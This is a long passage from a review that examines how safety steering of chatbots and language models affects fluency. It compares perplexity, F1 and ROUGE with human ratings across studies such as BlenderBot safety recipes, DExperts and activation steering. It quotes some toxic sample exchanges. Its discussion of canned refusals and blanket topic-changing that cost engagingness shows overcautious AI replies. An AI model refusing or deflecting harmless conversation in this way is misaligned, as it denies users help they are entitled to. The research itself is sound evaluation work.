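The classifier's higher figures don't explain the whole fall in perplexity. Cutting unsafe replies from 34.9% to 13.7% would lower perplexity to 12.08 if every reference were safe, and to 12.15 if 7% were unsafe. For a shift away from unsafe replies to explain the whole fall, the baseline would have had to give them 99.95% of its probability.

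These figures assume that the unsafe share is the same in every conversation. Removing the baseline's unsafe replies could help more if they were concentrated in a few conversations. For instance, the overall share would be 10% if one conversation in nine had 90% unsafe replies and the rest had none. The maximum gain would then be 0.256 nats per reply, still only a thirtieth of what is needed.

Prosocial references can therefore explain the direction of Das and Srihari's result but not its size. This fits their ablation, in which a version without the ProsocialDialog stage still reached a perplexity of 8.61.

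Kim and colleagues found a difference closer to the size one would expect. On ProsocialDialog, the version of Prost that first generates a rule of thumb had a perplexity of 6.22 and a BLEU-4 of 4.13, compared with 6.31 and 3.98 for the plain version. Judges found the first version more prosocial in 17.1% of comparisons and less so in 12.9%, with ties in the rest. Some of the 1.4% fall in perplexity may come from the content of the rules rather than from safer replies.

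### When steering also changes the wording

In practice, steering usually changes the wording of safe replies too. Fine-tuning in particular changes the probabilities of all kinds of words. We can account for this by adding the average change in loss within the safe references, weighted by 1 − r, and the average change within the unsafe references, weighted by r.

These extra terms can easily outweigh the original effect, because a small change at every token adds up over the reply. If steering makes each token of a safe reference 1% less probable, a 15-token reply loses 0.15 nats, more than the 0.105 nats the model could gain by eliminating all its unsafe replies. Conversely, a model that has learned a dataset's phrasing can gain far more than it would from safety alone.

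Das and Srihari give an example where the wording may matter more than safety. A user says that the driver in the next lane opened the car door and threw up everywhere. The baseline answers, "You should be so mad at them", while the new model answers, "Oh no, I'm sorry to hear that. What did you do?" Sympathetic openings like this are probably common in a dataset about emotional situations. A model that has learned them will predict the reference replies better, even in conversations where its replies were already harmless.

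Experiments on removing toxicity show both effects. Klein and Nabi (2024), in *Contrastive Perplexity for Controlled Generation*, fine-tuned Mistral-7b, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to prefer harmless paraphrases to toxic ones. They then measured its perplexity on validation sets with different proportions of toxic sentences. I calculated the last column myself.

| Toxic share of the test sentences | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Change |
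|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.03 | 3.59 | +18% |
| 50% | 4.33 | 6.53 | +51% |
| 75% | 4.78 | 7.43 | +55% |
| 100% | 5.04 | 7.94 | +58% |

The rise in perplexity after fine-tuning grows with the toxic share, as the two-group model predicts. But the model also predicts a slight improvement on the set with no toxic sentences, and perplexity rose by 18% there. The fine-tuning must have changed the probabilities of wordings within harmless text. The formula also implies that the increase in loss grows linearly with the toxic share, but most of the growth comes between 0% and 50%.

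*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) found the same pattern when toxic documents were filtered out of a model's training data. Under the strictest filter, the loss rose by 0.17 nats per token on the least toxic test documents and by 0.9 on the most toxic. This filter removed 78% of the training documents, so it also removed much harmless text.

### A better score shows resemblance

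Toxicity researchers sometimes treat higher perplexity as a success. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) takes a large rise on toxic tweets as evidence that the detoxification methods worked, and a smaller rise on harmless tweets as evidence of a cost. *Whispering Experts* (2024) describes a method that dampens the neurons most associated with toxic text. In Falcon-7B, this raised perplexity from 9.0 to 9.5 on Wikipedia text and from 171.0 to 311.9 on a collection of toxic text. Only the reference text differed between the two tests, so the results can't both measure how well the model writes.

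*Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) gives the standard split of the loss into two parts, neither of which measures good writing separately. The first is the entropy of the human text, meaning how unpredictable it is even to a perfect model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss that arises because the model's probabilities differ from the human ones. Steering can change only the second part, which shrinks whenever the model becomes more like the references, even if they are clumsy or cruel.

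A model can also resemble the references closely by this measure and still write badly. In *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) give an extreme example with images, a system that draws from an excellent model 1% of the time and produces noise the other 99%. The system assigns any real image at least a hundredth of the probability that the excellent model does, so its loss is higher by at most ln(100), or 4.61 nats per image, which is negligible when spread over thousands of pixels.

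Dialogue replies are much shorter, so the penalty per token is larger, but it is still small. If a model with a reference perplexity of 7.37 were changed to produce gibberish in 99% of its replies, its perplexity would rise to at most 10.02 with 15 tokens per reply, which is still better than the T5 baseline's 12.31. The fall in perplexity alone therefore could not rule out this behavior in Das and Srihari's model, though nobody has suggested that it behaves this way, and their human judges would have noticed.

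Welbl and colleagues prove a similar limit for filters that reject some of a model's outputs. If a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, it raises the loss per token by at most −ln(ε)/n, where n is the length of the text in tokens. Cutting the unsafe share from 10% to 1% is equivalent to filtering out ten of every eleven unsafe replies. This would raise perplexity by at most 17% for a 15-token reply and 0.24% for a 1,000-token document. They point out that even a filter that treated every mention of female actors as toxic would have only a small effect on the loss for long documents.

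Scores can also get worse without a matching loss of fluency. Welbl and colleagues' strictest filtering raised perplexity on the least toxic documents by about 19%. Yet across their methods, human ratings of grammar stayed within 4% of the unfiltered model's, and ratings of comprehensibility within 1%.

Output perplexity has a related problem when the prompt is toxic, because a harmless continuation is unexpected and so gets a high perplexity even if it is fluent. *Language Detoxification with Attribute-Discriminative Latent Space* (2022) reports a method whose output perplexity was 109% higher than that of DExperts, although human judges rated its fluency as comparable or higher. But the paper also attributes much of the increase to incoherent text that the model generated while avoiding toxic language, so the evidence is mixed.

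## What did other ways of making dialogue safer cost?

Das and Srihari never had people compare their model with an unsteered version of it. Other researchers made such comparisons between 2020 and 2023, and also reported automatic scores for many of the same systems. In several cases, the automatic score held steady or rose even though people liked the replies less than before.

In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) tested the widest range of methods. They worked on BlenderBot, a 2.7-billion-parameter chatbot that Roller and colleagues had trained on 1.5 billion Reddit examples and then on smaller sets of conversations between crowdworkers. Judges compared each safer version with the original for engagingness. The researchers measured F1 and perplexity on ConvAI2, one of the smaller datasets, in which crowdworkers get to know each other while playing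 assigned characters.

A classifier flagged 16.5% of the human replies on Reddit as unsafe, but only 3.9% of those in ConvAI2, where the writers were told to avoid toxic language. A list of offensive words flagged 8.8% on Reddit and 0.3% in ConvAI2. Even before steering, the classifier flagged a smaller share of BlenderBot's replies than of the human ones, 10.0% on Reddit and 1.8% on ConvAI2. On ConvAI2, safety itself could therefore do very little to raise a model's F1.

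### Filters that change the subject

The simplest method adds a filter without changing the model. A classifier checks the user's message and the model's draft reply. If it flags either one, the system instead replies "Hey do you want to talk about something else?" and suggests one of 1,087 topics.

To train their best filter, Xu and colleagues collected about 79,000 utterances by having crowdworkers goad chatbots into offensive remarks and label the results. They then had three people judge each system's replies in 180 separate dialogues of this kind. The judges found 55.0% of BlenderBot's replies safe without the filter and 94.4% with it. In one dialogue, a user talks about taking people's belongings in the park when they aren't looking. Unfiltered BlenderBot answers, "That sounds like a lot of fun", while the filtered system suggests talking about Cheetos.

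The filter didn't seem to make BlenderBot less engaging in ordinary conversations. Judges preferred the filtered system in 47% of comparisons and the original in 53%, which was not a significant difference. But the filter replaced only 0.3% of the replies in those conversations, so the judges were in effect comparing BlenderBot with itself. The filter rarely interrupts people who behave well, which is a real advantage, but we can't tell from this result how engaging the system is when the filter steps in. The filter must have replaced around two fifths or more of the replies in the adversarial dialogues to raise the share of safe replies as much as it did, but the judges rated only safety in those dialogues.

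A second filter avoided sensitive topics such as politics, religion, drugs and medical advice. It replaced 8.0% of replies in ordinary conversation, and judges preferred the original by 63% to 37%, a significant loss. Across the filters, losses didn't consistently grow with the number of replies replaced. A combination of the topic filter and a safety filter also replaced 8.0% of replies but tied with the original at 50% each, and Xu and colleagues say they don't know why. An older safety filter replaced 4.9%, and judges slightly preferred it to the original, by 55% to 45%. Chance variation between comparisons may be about as large as the effects they were meant to detect.

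### Canned replies in the training data

A filter requires running a second model alongside the chatbot, and anyone who downloads the chatbot can remove it. Xu and colleagues therefore also tried to train the chatbot itself to reply safely. Wherever a classifier flagged a training example, they replaced the human reply with a canned one, then trained the model as usual. They compared this with two ways of cleaning the Reddit data. Removing flagged examples left 70% of the data, while removing every author whose posts triggered the classifier more than 12% of the time left 30%.

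They trained smaller models of 400 million parameters from scratch for this comparison. Fine-tuning here means further training on the crowdworkers' conversations.

| Training data | Replies flagged on Reddit (%) | Perplexity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 15.9 | 17.3 | 0.153 |
| Without offensive authors | 11.1 | 17.2 | 0.157 |
| Without flagged examples | 5.8 | 17.2 | 0.154 |
| With canned replies | 0.05 | 18.2 | 0.072 |
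| With canned replies, then fine-tuning | 13.2 | 13.4 | 0.187 |
| With canned replies, then fine-tuning that includes many more of them | 0.2 | 13.4 | 0.186 |

Cleaning the data did not lower these scores, even when it removed 70% of the training examples. But the scores come from polite small talk, where a model trained without examples of abuse is at no disadvantage. Xu and colleagues warn that such a model may respond badly when a user is abusive, because their models often copy what the user has just said.

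With canned replies, the model changed the subject so often, even in harmless conversations, that its F1 fell by more than half. Its perplexity rose by only 5%, so the damage would have looked slight from perplexity alone.

A short calculation shows how this can happen. Raising perplexity from 17.3 to 18.2 adds 0.76 nats to the loss of a 15-token reply. A model would add that much loss by moving 53% of its probability to canned lines and leaving the relative probabilities of all other replies unchanged (own calculation). The remaining 47% is spread over a vast number of sentences. Each canned line is then far more probable than any particular ordinary reply, even with the 53% divided among 1,087 topics, so beam search will tend to pick a canned line almost every time. F1 reflects this change because it scores the replies the model writes, while reference perplexity reflects only that human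 replies have become about half as probable.

Fine-tuning restored F1 but undid most of the safety training. The share of flagged replies rose from 0.05% to 13.2%, close to the 15.9% for the model with no safety measures. Xu and colleagues got both a low rate of flagged replies and a normal F1 only when they mixed many canned replies into the fine-tuning data. They don't report a fine-tuned 400-million-parameter model without safety measures, so the remaining loss of fluency is unknown. The fine-tuned models that had been trained on cleaned data had slightly better perplexities, 12.8 and 13.1, and slightly lower F1 scores, 0.184 and 0.185.

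### Where F1 and the judges disagreed

Xu and colleagues tried two kinds of canned reply on the full-size BlenderBot: a change of subject, and a bland apology ("I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say") followed by thanks for sharing.

The version fine-tuned with the bland apology had the highest F1, 0.189 compared with 0.182 for the original, but judges liked it least. They preferred the original by 60% to 40%, a significant difference. The version that changed the subject had an F1 of 0.187, and judges preferred the original by 54% to 46%, which could be chance. A third version, which had learned to change the subject from the start of its training, had the lowest F1, 0.173, and judges preferred the original by 55% to 45%, which was also not significant.

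The improvement in F1 can't come from safer replies. The share of flagged replies on ConvAI2 fell from 1.8% to 0.6%, which would raise F1 only from 0.182 to 0.184 even if flagged replies had no words in common with the references (own calculation). A likelier cause is the fine-tuning itself, which mixed the canned replies with more ordinary conversations like those in ConvAI2.

F1 also did not reflect how often the model used its canned reply. The table shows the results as Xu and colleagues gave the bland apologies more weight in training.

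| Safety weight | Canned replies on Reddit (%) | Canned replies on ConvAI2 (%) | F1 on ConvAI2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17.1 | 0.2 | 0.188 |
| 0.2 | 45.8 | 0.2 | 0.188 |
| 0.3 | 50.4 | 1.2 | 0.189 |
| 0.4 | 50.9 | 1.0 | 0.185 |
| 0.5 | 57.0 | 1.3 | 0.188 |
| 1.0 | 83.4 | 2.3 | 0.187 |

At the highest weight, the model apologised in five out of six replies to Reddit users, but its F1 was almost the same as at the lowest weight. This is because F1 was measured on ConvAI2, where the share of canned apologies rose only from 0.2% to 2.3% (third column). Even if every canned reply there had scored zero, that increase would have lowered F1 by only 0.004 (own calculation), which is no more than the fluctuation between neighbouring rows.

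Why judges disliked the apologetic version is less clear. Xu and colleagues suggest that changing the topic at least continues the conversation in an interesting way. But the judged version (weight 0.3) apologised in 1.2% of its replies on ConvAI2, so if the judged conversations were similar, most contained few or no apologies. Training on bland text may also have made the other replies blander, which neither F1 nor the count of canned replies would detect.

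F1 does reflect large differences in ability between chatbots. GPT-2, a general language model, scored 0.071 and lost to BlenderBot by 77% to 23%. DialoGPT, a model trained on Reddit conversations, scored 0.114 and lost by 76% to 24%. When forced to write longer replies, it scored 0.144 and lost by 66% to 34%. But F1 failed to reflect the much smaller differences between versions of one model.

Scores can also get worse without any sign that people mind. Xu and colleagues trained one version of BlenderBot to avoid gendered words, which cut the share of replies that the classifier flagged on Reddit from 10.0% to 5.3%. Perplexity rose from 8.8 to 9.7, but judges were split 50–50 between this version and the original. The references contain words such as "she" and "father", so a model that avoids those words must predict the references less well. On the adversarial dialogues, the new version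 was hardly safer than the original, with 55.6% of replies safe against 55.0%.

Blocking offensive words during decoding left F1 almost unchanged, at 0.181, but achieved little. With the two word lists that Xu and colleagues tried, the classifier still flagged 9.1% and 7.9% of replies on Reddit, because the model produced offensive replies using permitted words. Since blocking barely changed the replies, its small effect on F1 is unsurprising.

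### Safety examples in the prompt

Canned replies are safe but not prosocial. In user studies that Xu and colleagues review, people enjoyed chatbots that answered abuse with apologetic, emotional replies more than chatbots that evaded it or retaliated. In *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety*, Meade, Gella and colleagues (2023) tried to make models answer the user's remark directly, without any training. For each remark, they took up to ten similar conversations with prosocial replies from ProsocialDialog and put them in the prompt before the current conversation. They tested the method mainly on OPT, a family of general language models.

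The first results are from the 30-billion-parameter version, on ProsocialDialog conversations that were not among the examples. Self-BLEU measures how similar a model's replies are to one another, so a higher value means less variety.

| Examples in the prompt | ROUGE-1 | F1 | Self-BLEU | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.21 | 17.10 | 5.55 | 22.2 |
| Ten chosen at random | 22.62 | 20.78 | 13.10 | 26.6 |
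| Ten similar ones | 24.81 | 23.04 | 12.26 | 30.6 |

Overlap with the references rose sharply, but the replies also became more alike and 38% longer. Random examples with no particular connection to the user's remark produced about 60% of the gain in ROUGE-1 (own calculation). Much of the improvement must therefore come from imitating the general style of ProsocialDialog, which the references share because the same group of crowdworkers wrote them. Similarly, when Meade and colleagues shuffled the safe replies among the ten examples, so that they no longer answered the right remarks, the method still improved safety just as much.

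The gain nearly disappeared when the references came from a different dataset. On Commonsense-Dialogues, which contains harmless everyday conversations, ten safety examples raised the ROUGE-1 of a 13-billion-parameter OPT model only from 12.88 to 13.37, with a standard deviation of 0.46 between runs. A small gain is expected if resemblance to the references drives the score. The result is also mildly reassuring, because the safety examples did no visible harm in conversations where they weren't needed.

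For the human evaluation, Meade and colleagues drew 150 conversations from ProsocialDialog and 150 from DiaSafety, a set of remarks that tend to provoke unsafe replies. Three annotators compared each pair of replies from the 30-billion-parameter model, one generated with examples and one without. Each cell gives the percentage of wins with examples, then without.

| Dataset | More prosocial | More engaging | More coherent |
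|---|---|---|---|
| ProsocialDialog | 71.11 / 8.67 | 35.33 / 45.78 | 54.00 / 14.22 |
| DiaSafety | 56.67 / 14.44 | 54.22 / 26.67 | 50.22 / 16.67 |

According to the paper's abstract, reducing toxicity did not make the model less engaging or coherent, and the discussion makes the same claim about "other generation qualities". This is true of coherence on both datasets and of engagingness on DiaSafety. On ProsocialDialog, however, annotators found the model more engaging without the safety examples, by about ten percentage points. Overlap with the references had risen a lot on that same dataset.

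The loss might be partly chance. The percentages correspond to 450 individual votes, although Meade and colleagues describe them as majority votes. A sign test on all 450 votes, excluding ties, gives a p-value of 0.014, while treating them as only 150 independent judgements gives 0.16 (own calculation). The annotators also agreed poorly on engagingness, with a kappa of 0.16, compared with 0.52 for prosociality.

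A sample reply from a smaller OPT model suggests why people might prefer the unsteered version. A user has decided to trust a girl because she seems kind. Without examples, the model's reply is "If I am not mistaken, she is a witch." With examples, the reply is a warning that "it is difficult to trust people if you don't know them well". The warning is sensible, but some people would rather continue the conversation about the witch. DiaSafety consists of single remarks, many of them insults, and an unsteered model may be unpleasant to talk to in those exchanges.

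The gain in coherence is the best evidence in this study that steering didn't make replies less fluent, even though the question covered relevance as well as coherence. But OPT is a general language model with no special training in conversation, so ten sample dialogues of any kind might have made it more coherent. Meade and colleagues tried ordinary dialogues as examples, but they reported only how safe the replies were. The steered model also beat BlenderBot 3, a chatbot of the same size trained on conversations, on all three questions on both datasets, including engagingness on ProsocialDialog (56.44% to 23.33%). So the steered model wasn't dull by the standards of chatbots at the time, even though it lost to plain OPT on engagingness.

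### Fine-tuning and guided decoding

Meade and colleagues also compared their prompts with methods that change the model or its decoding, using a 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model on DiaSafety. One method fine-tuned the model on ProsocialDialog, another dataset of safe replies and three datasets of casual conversation. Another, Director, trains the model to classify toxic tokens as well as generate text, and lowers the probability of those tokens during generation.

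A classifier rated 57.8% of the original model's replies safe, compared with 74.2% after fine-tuning, 77.6% with ten examples in the prompt and 79.8% with Director. DEB, a model trained to judge whether a reply fits the conversation, rated 88.0% of the original model's replies relevant and 87.0% of those written with examples in the prompt, but only 73.5% after fine-tuning and 72.0% with Director. When one user said that the Chinese will cheat at anything, Director replied, "Your opinion is quite wrong." This reply is fluent, safe and relevant, but it gives the user little to respond to.

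GPT-3.5, a later OpenAI model, also compared replies from the systems and chose the more helpful, relevant, detailed and respectful one. The fine-tuned model won 41.9% of its comparisons and Director 43.0%, almost the same as the original model's 42.9%. The model with examples in its prompt won 69.1%. These results suggest that fine-tuning and Director made no difference to the quality of the replies, although the DEB scores suggest they made it considerably worse. One possible explanation is that the replies became duller but more respectful, and GPT-3.5 weighed both. No human judges rated these systems, and Meade and colleagues advise against drawing firm conclusions from GPT-3.5's choices.

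### Adding rules of thumb

Kim and colleagues trained two versions of Prost, one steered by rules of thumb and one not, that otherwise differ little. The version with rules had slightly better perplexity and BLEU-4, and an F1 of 31.13 against 30.30. On 400 test conversations, judges preferred it overall 29.6% to 21.9%, with ties in the rest. They also found it more coherent, 15.6% to 12.7%, but very slightly less respectful, 9.7% to 10.9%.

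Here the automatic scores and the judges' ratings agree, but the differences are small. If each conversation counts as one judgement, the p-value is about 0.03 for the overall preference and about 0.28 for the lead in coherence (own calculation). Both versions were also trained on prosocial replies, so the comparison measures the effect of adding rules, not of prosocial training.

Kim and colleagues also report scores for Prost on six casual datasets. Writing rules hardly affected these scores, with perplexity differing by at most 0.07 between the two versions and F1 falling by at most 0.46 points. Their table lists nearly the same scores for the pretrained model on which they built Prost. However, that model had almost certainly trained on ProsocialDialog too, because its scores on that dataset are identical to those of Prost with the annotators' own rules. The comparison therefore can't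 show whether prosocial training harms casual conversation.

An experiment with GPT-3 came closer to a comparison with an unsteered model. A separate model, Canary, generated a suitable rule for each conversation, and GPT-3 was prompted to explain the rule gently. Judges preferred the replies with rules two to three times as often as those without, both for prosociality and overall. The steered replies were as good or better on engagement, respect and coherence. The rule's relevance mattered, since judges preferred relevant rules to irrelevant or random ones by 55.7% to 28.4%. Canary had classified all these conversations as problematic, which gives a model that objects an obvious advantage over one that goes along with the user.

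### When generated text becomes more predictable

Khalatbari, Bang and colleagues (2023), in *Learn What NOT to Learn*, report the largest improvement in a fluency score. They fine-tuned a small version of BlenderBot with the help of two other models, one trained on toxic conversations and one on safe ones. Their training loss is:

loss = ξ × ordinary loss − γ × JS(model, toxic model) + λ × JS(model, safe model)

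JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to the next token and grows as their probabilities become more different. Training with this loss makes the chatbot's predictions more like the safe model's and less like the toxic model's. The weights ξ, γ and λ set the balance between safety and ordinary conversation.

The toxicity score fell from 3.13 for the original BlenderBot to 0.61 for the new model, and the perplexity of the generated replies fell from 14.77 to 7.31. Khalatbari and colleagues read the lower perplexity as a gain in fluency, though it also falls when replies become more conventional. Their measure of diversity, the number of different words in a reply, fell from 23.3 to 17.4. They attribute part of this drop to canned lines, which made up 10.2% of the original model's replies and none of the new model's. The replies may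 also have become shorter, which would lower the count.

Most of the fall in perplexity doesn't require the new loss. Ordinary fine-tuning on only the safe replies in the same dataset lowered perplexity to 7.96, which is 91% of the full fall (own calculation). When the unsafe replies were included, perplexity was higher, at 15.67.

Human judges compared the new model with the BlenderBot fine-tuned on both safe and unsafe replies and with Defender, which finds and masks the words that may have led to a toxic reply, then generates the reply again. They did not compare it with the original BlenderBot. Khalatbari and colleagues report that the judges found the new model almost five times as fluent (coherent, grammatical and meaningful) as the fine-tuned BlenderBot and nearly six times as fluent as Defender.

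These ratings fit poorly with output perplexity. Defender's perplexity was 8.11, close to the new model's 7.31, while the fine-tuned BlenderBot's was more than twice as high. If output perplexity tracked fluency, the new model's lead over Defender should have been smaller than its lead over the fine-tuned BlenderBot, but it was larger. Defender also used the fewest different words per reply, 12.3, so its low perplexity may reflect short or repetitive text. The ratings do show that the new model writes better than two other steered systems, but it is still unclear whether it writes better or worse than the original BlenderBot.

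### Dialogue studies from 2025 and 2026

Two older datasets, ProsocialDialog and the adversarial conversations with BlenderBot, still appear in a 2025 competition on evaluating chatbots, according to its organisers' *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (2025). But in recent studies, researchers seldom ask people to compare a chatbot's language before and after steering.

*SEDATE* (2026) comes close to answering this question with a human evaluation of a safety method in seven languages. Annotators compared 70 pairs of replies, one from the method and one from a rival, the same kind of model steered with a safety prompt. They judged coherence by which reply was clearer, more fluent and easier to follow. The method was at least as safe as the rival in 76% of pairs and at least as coherent in 66%, and the paper concludes that safety did not reduce fluency or coherence. But annotators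 found the rival more coherent in the other 34%, about 24 pairs. Because both systems were steered, the evaluation can't show how steering affects fluency compared with no steering.

The canned apology and the prosocial objection have modern counterparts in refusing a dangerous request outright and giving whatever help is safe. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares models trained in these two ways. Human reviewers found the second kind substantially more useful, and it gave 33% fewer clearly unsafe replies in the controlled comparison. As with BlenderBot, the form of the safe reply mattered, although the reviewers rated usefulness and not fluency. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) scores whether a model that refuses a harmful request also offers an ethical alternative.

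Steering can also reduce a chatbot's warmth. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) starts from the finding that training chatbots to be warm can make them easier to talk into harmful replies. Rewriting the users' side of the training conversations to be less agreeable restored much of the lost safety, but the models were then no warmer than before the training. When the researchers also rewrote the chatbot's side to add warm replies that calm the situation, all four models became safer and warmer than they were originally. The loss of warmth therefore came from the particular training data, not from making the models safer.

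*Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) compares COSMO, the chatbot trained partly on ProsocialDialog, with general-purpose chat models. It uses GPT-4o ratings and measures of repetition across a whole dialogue, which could reveal sameness that word overlap misses. But the chatbots differ in much more than their prosocial training, so the comparison can't isolate that training's effect on fluency.

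The table shows automatic scores alongside human judgements for the main comparisons with an unsteered model. It also includes Prost and the small BlenderBot, although no human comparison with an unsteered model exists for either. Human results list the steered version's win percentage first.

| Method | Change in automatic score | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot with the best safety filter | None reported | Engagingness 47–53, not significant |
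| BlenderBot with a filter for sensitive topics | None reported | Engagingness 37–63 |
| BlenderBot fine-tuned with bland apologies | F1 0.182 → 0.189 | Engagingness 40–60 |
| BlenderBot fine-tuned to change the subject | F1 0.182 → 0.187 | Engagingness 46–54, not significant |
| BlenderBot trained from scratch to change the subject | F1 0.182 → 0.173 | Engagingness 45–55, not significant |
| BlenderBot trained to avoid gendered words | Perplexity 8.8 → 9.7 | Engagingness 50–50 |
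| OPT-30B with safety examples, on ProsocialDialog | ROUGE-1 19.21 → 24.81 | Engagingness 35–46, coherence 54–14 |
| OPT-30B with safety examples, on DiaSafety | No safe references to compare with | Engagingness 54–27, coherence 50–17 |
| OPT-6.7B fine-tuned on safe replies | DEB 88.0 → 73.5 | None |
| OPT-6.7B with Director | DEB 88.0 → 72.0 | None |
| GPT-3 with rules from Canary | None reported | Preferred overall two to three times as often |
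| Prost with rules, against Prost without | F1 30.30 → 31.13 | Overall 30–22, coherence 16–13 |
| Small BlenderBot with the contrastive loss | Output perplexity 14.77 → 7.31 | Only against other steered systems |

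## When does steering away from toxic text damage the text?

Few of the dialogue studies varied the strength of steering to see when the language breaks down. Researchers have done this more often with text continuation, in which a language model writes the next few words of a text, and they found that steering does sometimes garble the output. Many of these experiments use RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 100,000 sentence openings from the web, some of them toxic. They usually measure toxicity as the share of prompts for which a classifier labels at least one of 25 continuations toxic.

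### Steering with an expert and an anti-expert

DExperts, one of the baselines in Das and Srihari's dialogue study, changes only the decoding. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, combined three models: GPT-2 Large as the base, an "expert" fine-tuned on harmless online comments, and an "anti-expert" fine-tuned on toxic ones. At each step, all three process the text so far and give every possible next token a probability. The system then computes:

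new probability ∝ P(base) × (P(expert) / P(anti-expert))^α

It rescales the results to sum to one and draws a token. The ratio exceeds 1 for tokens more typical of harmless comments, and α sets how strong the steering is.

Suppose the text so far is "My new boss is an" and there are only three candidates. The numbers are invented.

| Next word | Base | Ratio | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
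| idiot | 60% | 0.1 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| excellent | 39% | 2 | 84.8% | 70.7% | 13.2% |
| helpful | 1% | 8 | 8.7% | 29.0% | 86.8% |

Moderate steering replaces the insult with a compliment, but strong steering produces "an helpful", because the ratio grows exponentially with α while the low probability the base model gives to the ungrammatical word stays the same. The ratio is also least reliable for unlikely words like this one, since it divides one tiny probability by another.

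Liu and colleagues therefore let the system choose only among the base model's most probable tokens, those that together make up 90% of the probability. In the example, this rule removes "helpful". The rule doesn't help when nearly all the probable words are toxic, because no good candidate is left.

On 10,000 harmless prompts, steering with α = 2 cut the toxicity measure from 52.0% to 12.8% and raised output perplexity from 25.45 to 32.41. When Liu and colleagues dropped the expert and steered only away from the anti-expert, perplexity rose to 52.02 and the continuations became more repetitive. This is probably because the expert and anti-expert both learned the general style of online comments, which cancels out in the ratio between them. Without the expert, the system would avoid that style along with the toxicity.

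### Adding a direction to the activations

Activation steering intervenes earlier, before the model has computed any probabilities. As a language model processes a token, it keeps a long list of numbers, its internal state, which each layer updates. Researchers run toxic and harmless texts through the model, average the states for each group and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction, v, that points from toxic towards harmless. While the model generates text, they change its state h at chosen places:

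new h = h + α × v

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *DeStein*, took unusual care over the pairs of texts used to compute v. They generated 10,000 texts with GPT-2 Large, kept the 500 most toxic and used GPT-4 to rewrite them politely. They then kept only pairs in which the model assigned both texts about the same probability, because otherwise v might also capture a difference in fluency. They still call the result an approximation.

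Increasing the steering strength α amplifies any content in v that is unrelated to toxicity. It also weakens the influence of the original state, because most models rescale the state to a standard size before each layer uses it. If the original state has length 10 and v is perpendicular to it, the original makes up 80% of the squared length after adding a vector of length 5, but only 20% after adding one of length 20 (own calculation). In the second case, the next layer receives mostly the same vector at every token, whatever the prompt was about.

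### How strength relates to fluency

In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) found the collapse in one model but not in another. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's state into thousands of features, each with its own direction. They picked the features that responded to profanity and subtracted their directions from the model's state during generation. At a strength of 1, they subtracted a feature's direction multiplied by the highest value that feature reached in the autoencoder's training data.

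GPT-4o-mini then judged 250 continuations per setting as coherent, somewhat incoherent or incoherent. When the researchers steered GPT-2 Small at every token, almost everything it wrote was incoherent at strengths of 1.5 and above. Toxicity came close to zero at strengths of 2 and above, but this is weak evidence of success because gibberish contains few recognisable insults. Gemma-2-2B, a newer and much larger Google model, stayed about as fluent as before even at a strength of 2.5, except in one variant that steered a whole text at one particular layer whenever any of its tokens triggered a toxic feature.

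Goyal and colleagues suggest that Gemma's size may help it tolerate steering, or that the difference may come from the two autoencoders, which have different designs. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Steering GPT-2 only when a toxic feature was active preserved most of its fluency but removed less toxicity.

GPT-2's largest drop on seven standard benchmarks was only about 6%, at a steering strength that made nearly all its text incoherent. Tests of this kind usually have a model rank given answers rather than write its own.

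In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) steer only the attention heads that appear most responsible for toxic output. Attention heads are the components that gather information from earlier tokens. The paper reports both perplexity and scores from 0 to 2 given by a judge model, again GPT-4o-mini. The table shows results on one dataset, with the unsteered model first each time.

| Model (heads steered) | Strength | Toxicity | Perplexity | Judged fluency |
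|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B (36) | 0 → 5 → 10 | 0.48 → 0.36 → 0.23 | 13.0 → 13.4 → 21.9 | 1.47 → 1.37 → 0.79 |
| LLaMA-3-8B (72) | 0 → 5 → 10 | 0.48 → 0.32 → 0.01 | 13.0 → 14.0 → 29.9 | 1.47 → 1.28 → 0.45 |
| Vicuna-7B (36) | 0 → 5 → 10 | 0.39 → 0.36 → 0.33 | 12.9 → 14.5 → 20.9 | 1.78 → 1.76 → 1.58 |
| Mistral-7B (18) | 0 → 2 → 5 | 0.31 → 0.29 → 0.05 | 9.4 → 9.5 → 71.8 | 1.83 → 1.79 → 0.30 |
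| Qwen-7B (72) | 0 → 5 → 10 | 0.46 → 0.41 → 0.44 | 12.2 → 12.6 → 17.1 | 1.97 → 1.97 → 1.88 |

Toxicity fell almost to zero only in the two settings where fluency collapsed. For Qwen, the higher strength worsened perplexity without reducing toxicity. The judge's fluency scores also show differences that perplexity doesn't. With 36 heads steered at strength 10, perplexity rose by similar amounts for LLaMA (68%) and Vicuna (62%), but judged fluency fell by almost half for LLaMA and only 11% for Vicuna (own calculation).

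Two human annotators rated 60 LLaMA continuations per system, with steering at the moderate setting of 36 heads and strength 5. Average fluency was 1.89 out of 2 without steering and 1.79 with it. GPT-4o-mini's scores did not show this slight drop, averaging 1.46 for both versions over the same three datasets (own calculation). Wang and colleagues did not have people rate the stronger settings.

The decline is often abrupt. Li and colleagues plotted perplexity against the reduction in toxicity for GPT-2 Large and found that the text deteriorated sharply past a certain threshold. They argue that this doesn't matter in practice, because toxicity had already fallen to 0.030 by then, too low for people to notice. That is encouraging for their method on this model, but the LLaMA and Mistral results above show that text with near-zero toxicity can also be broken.

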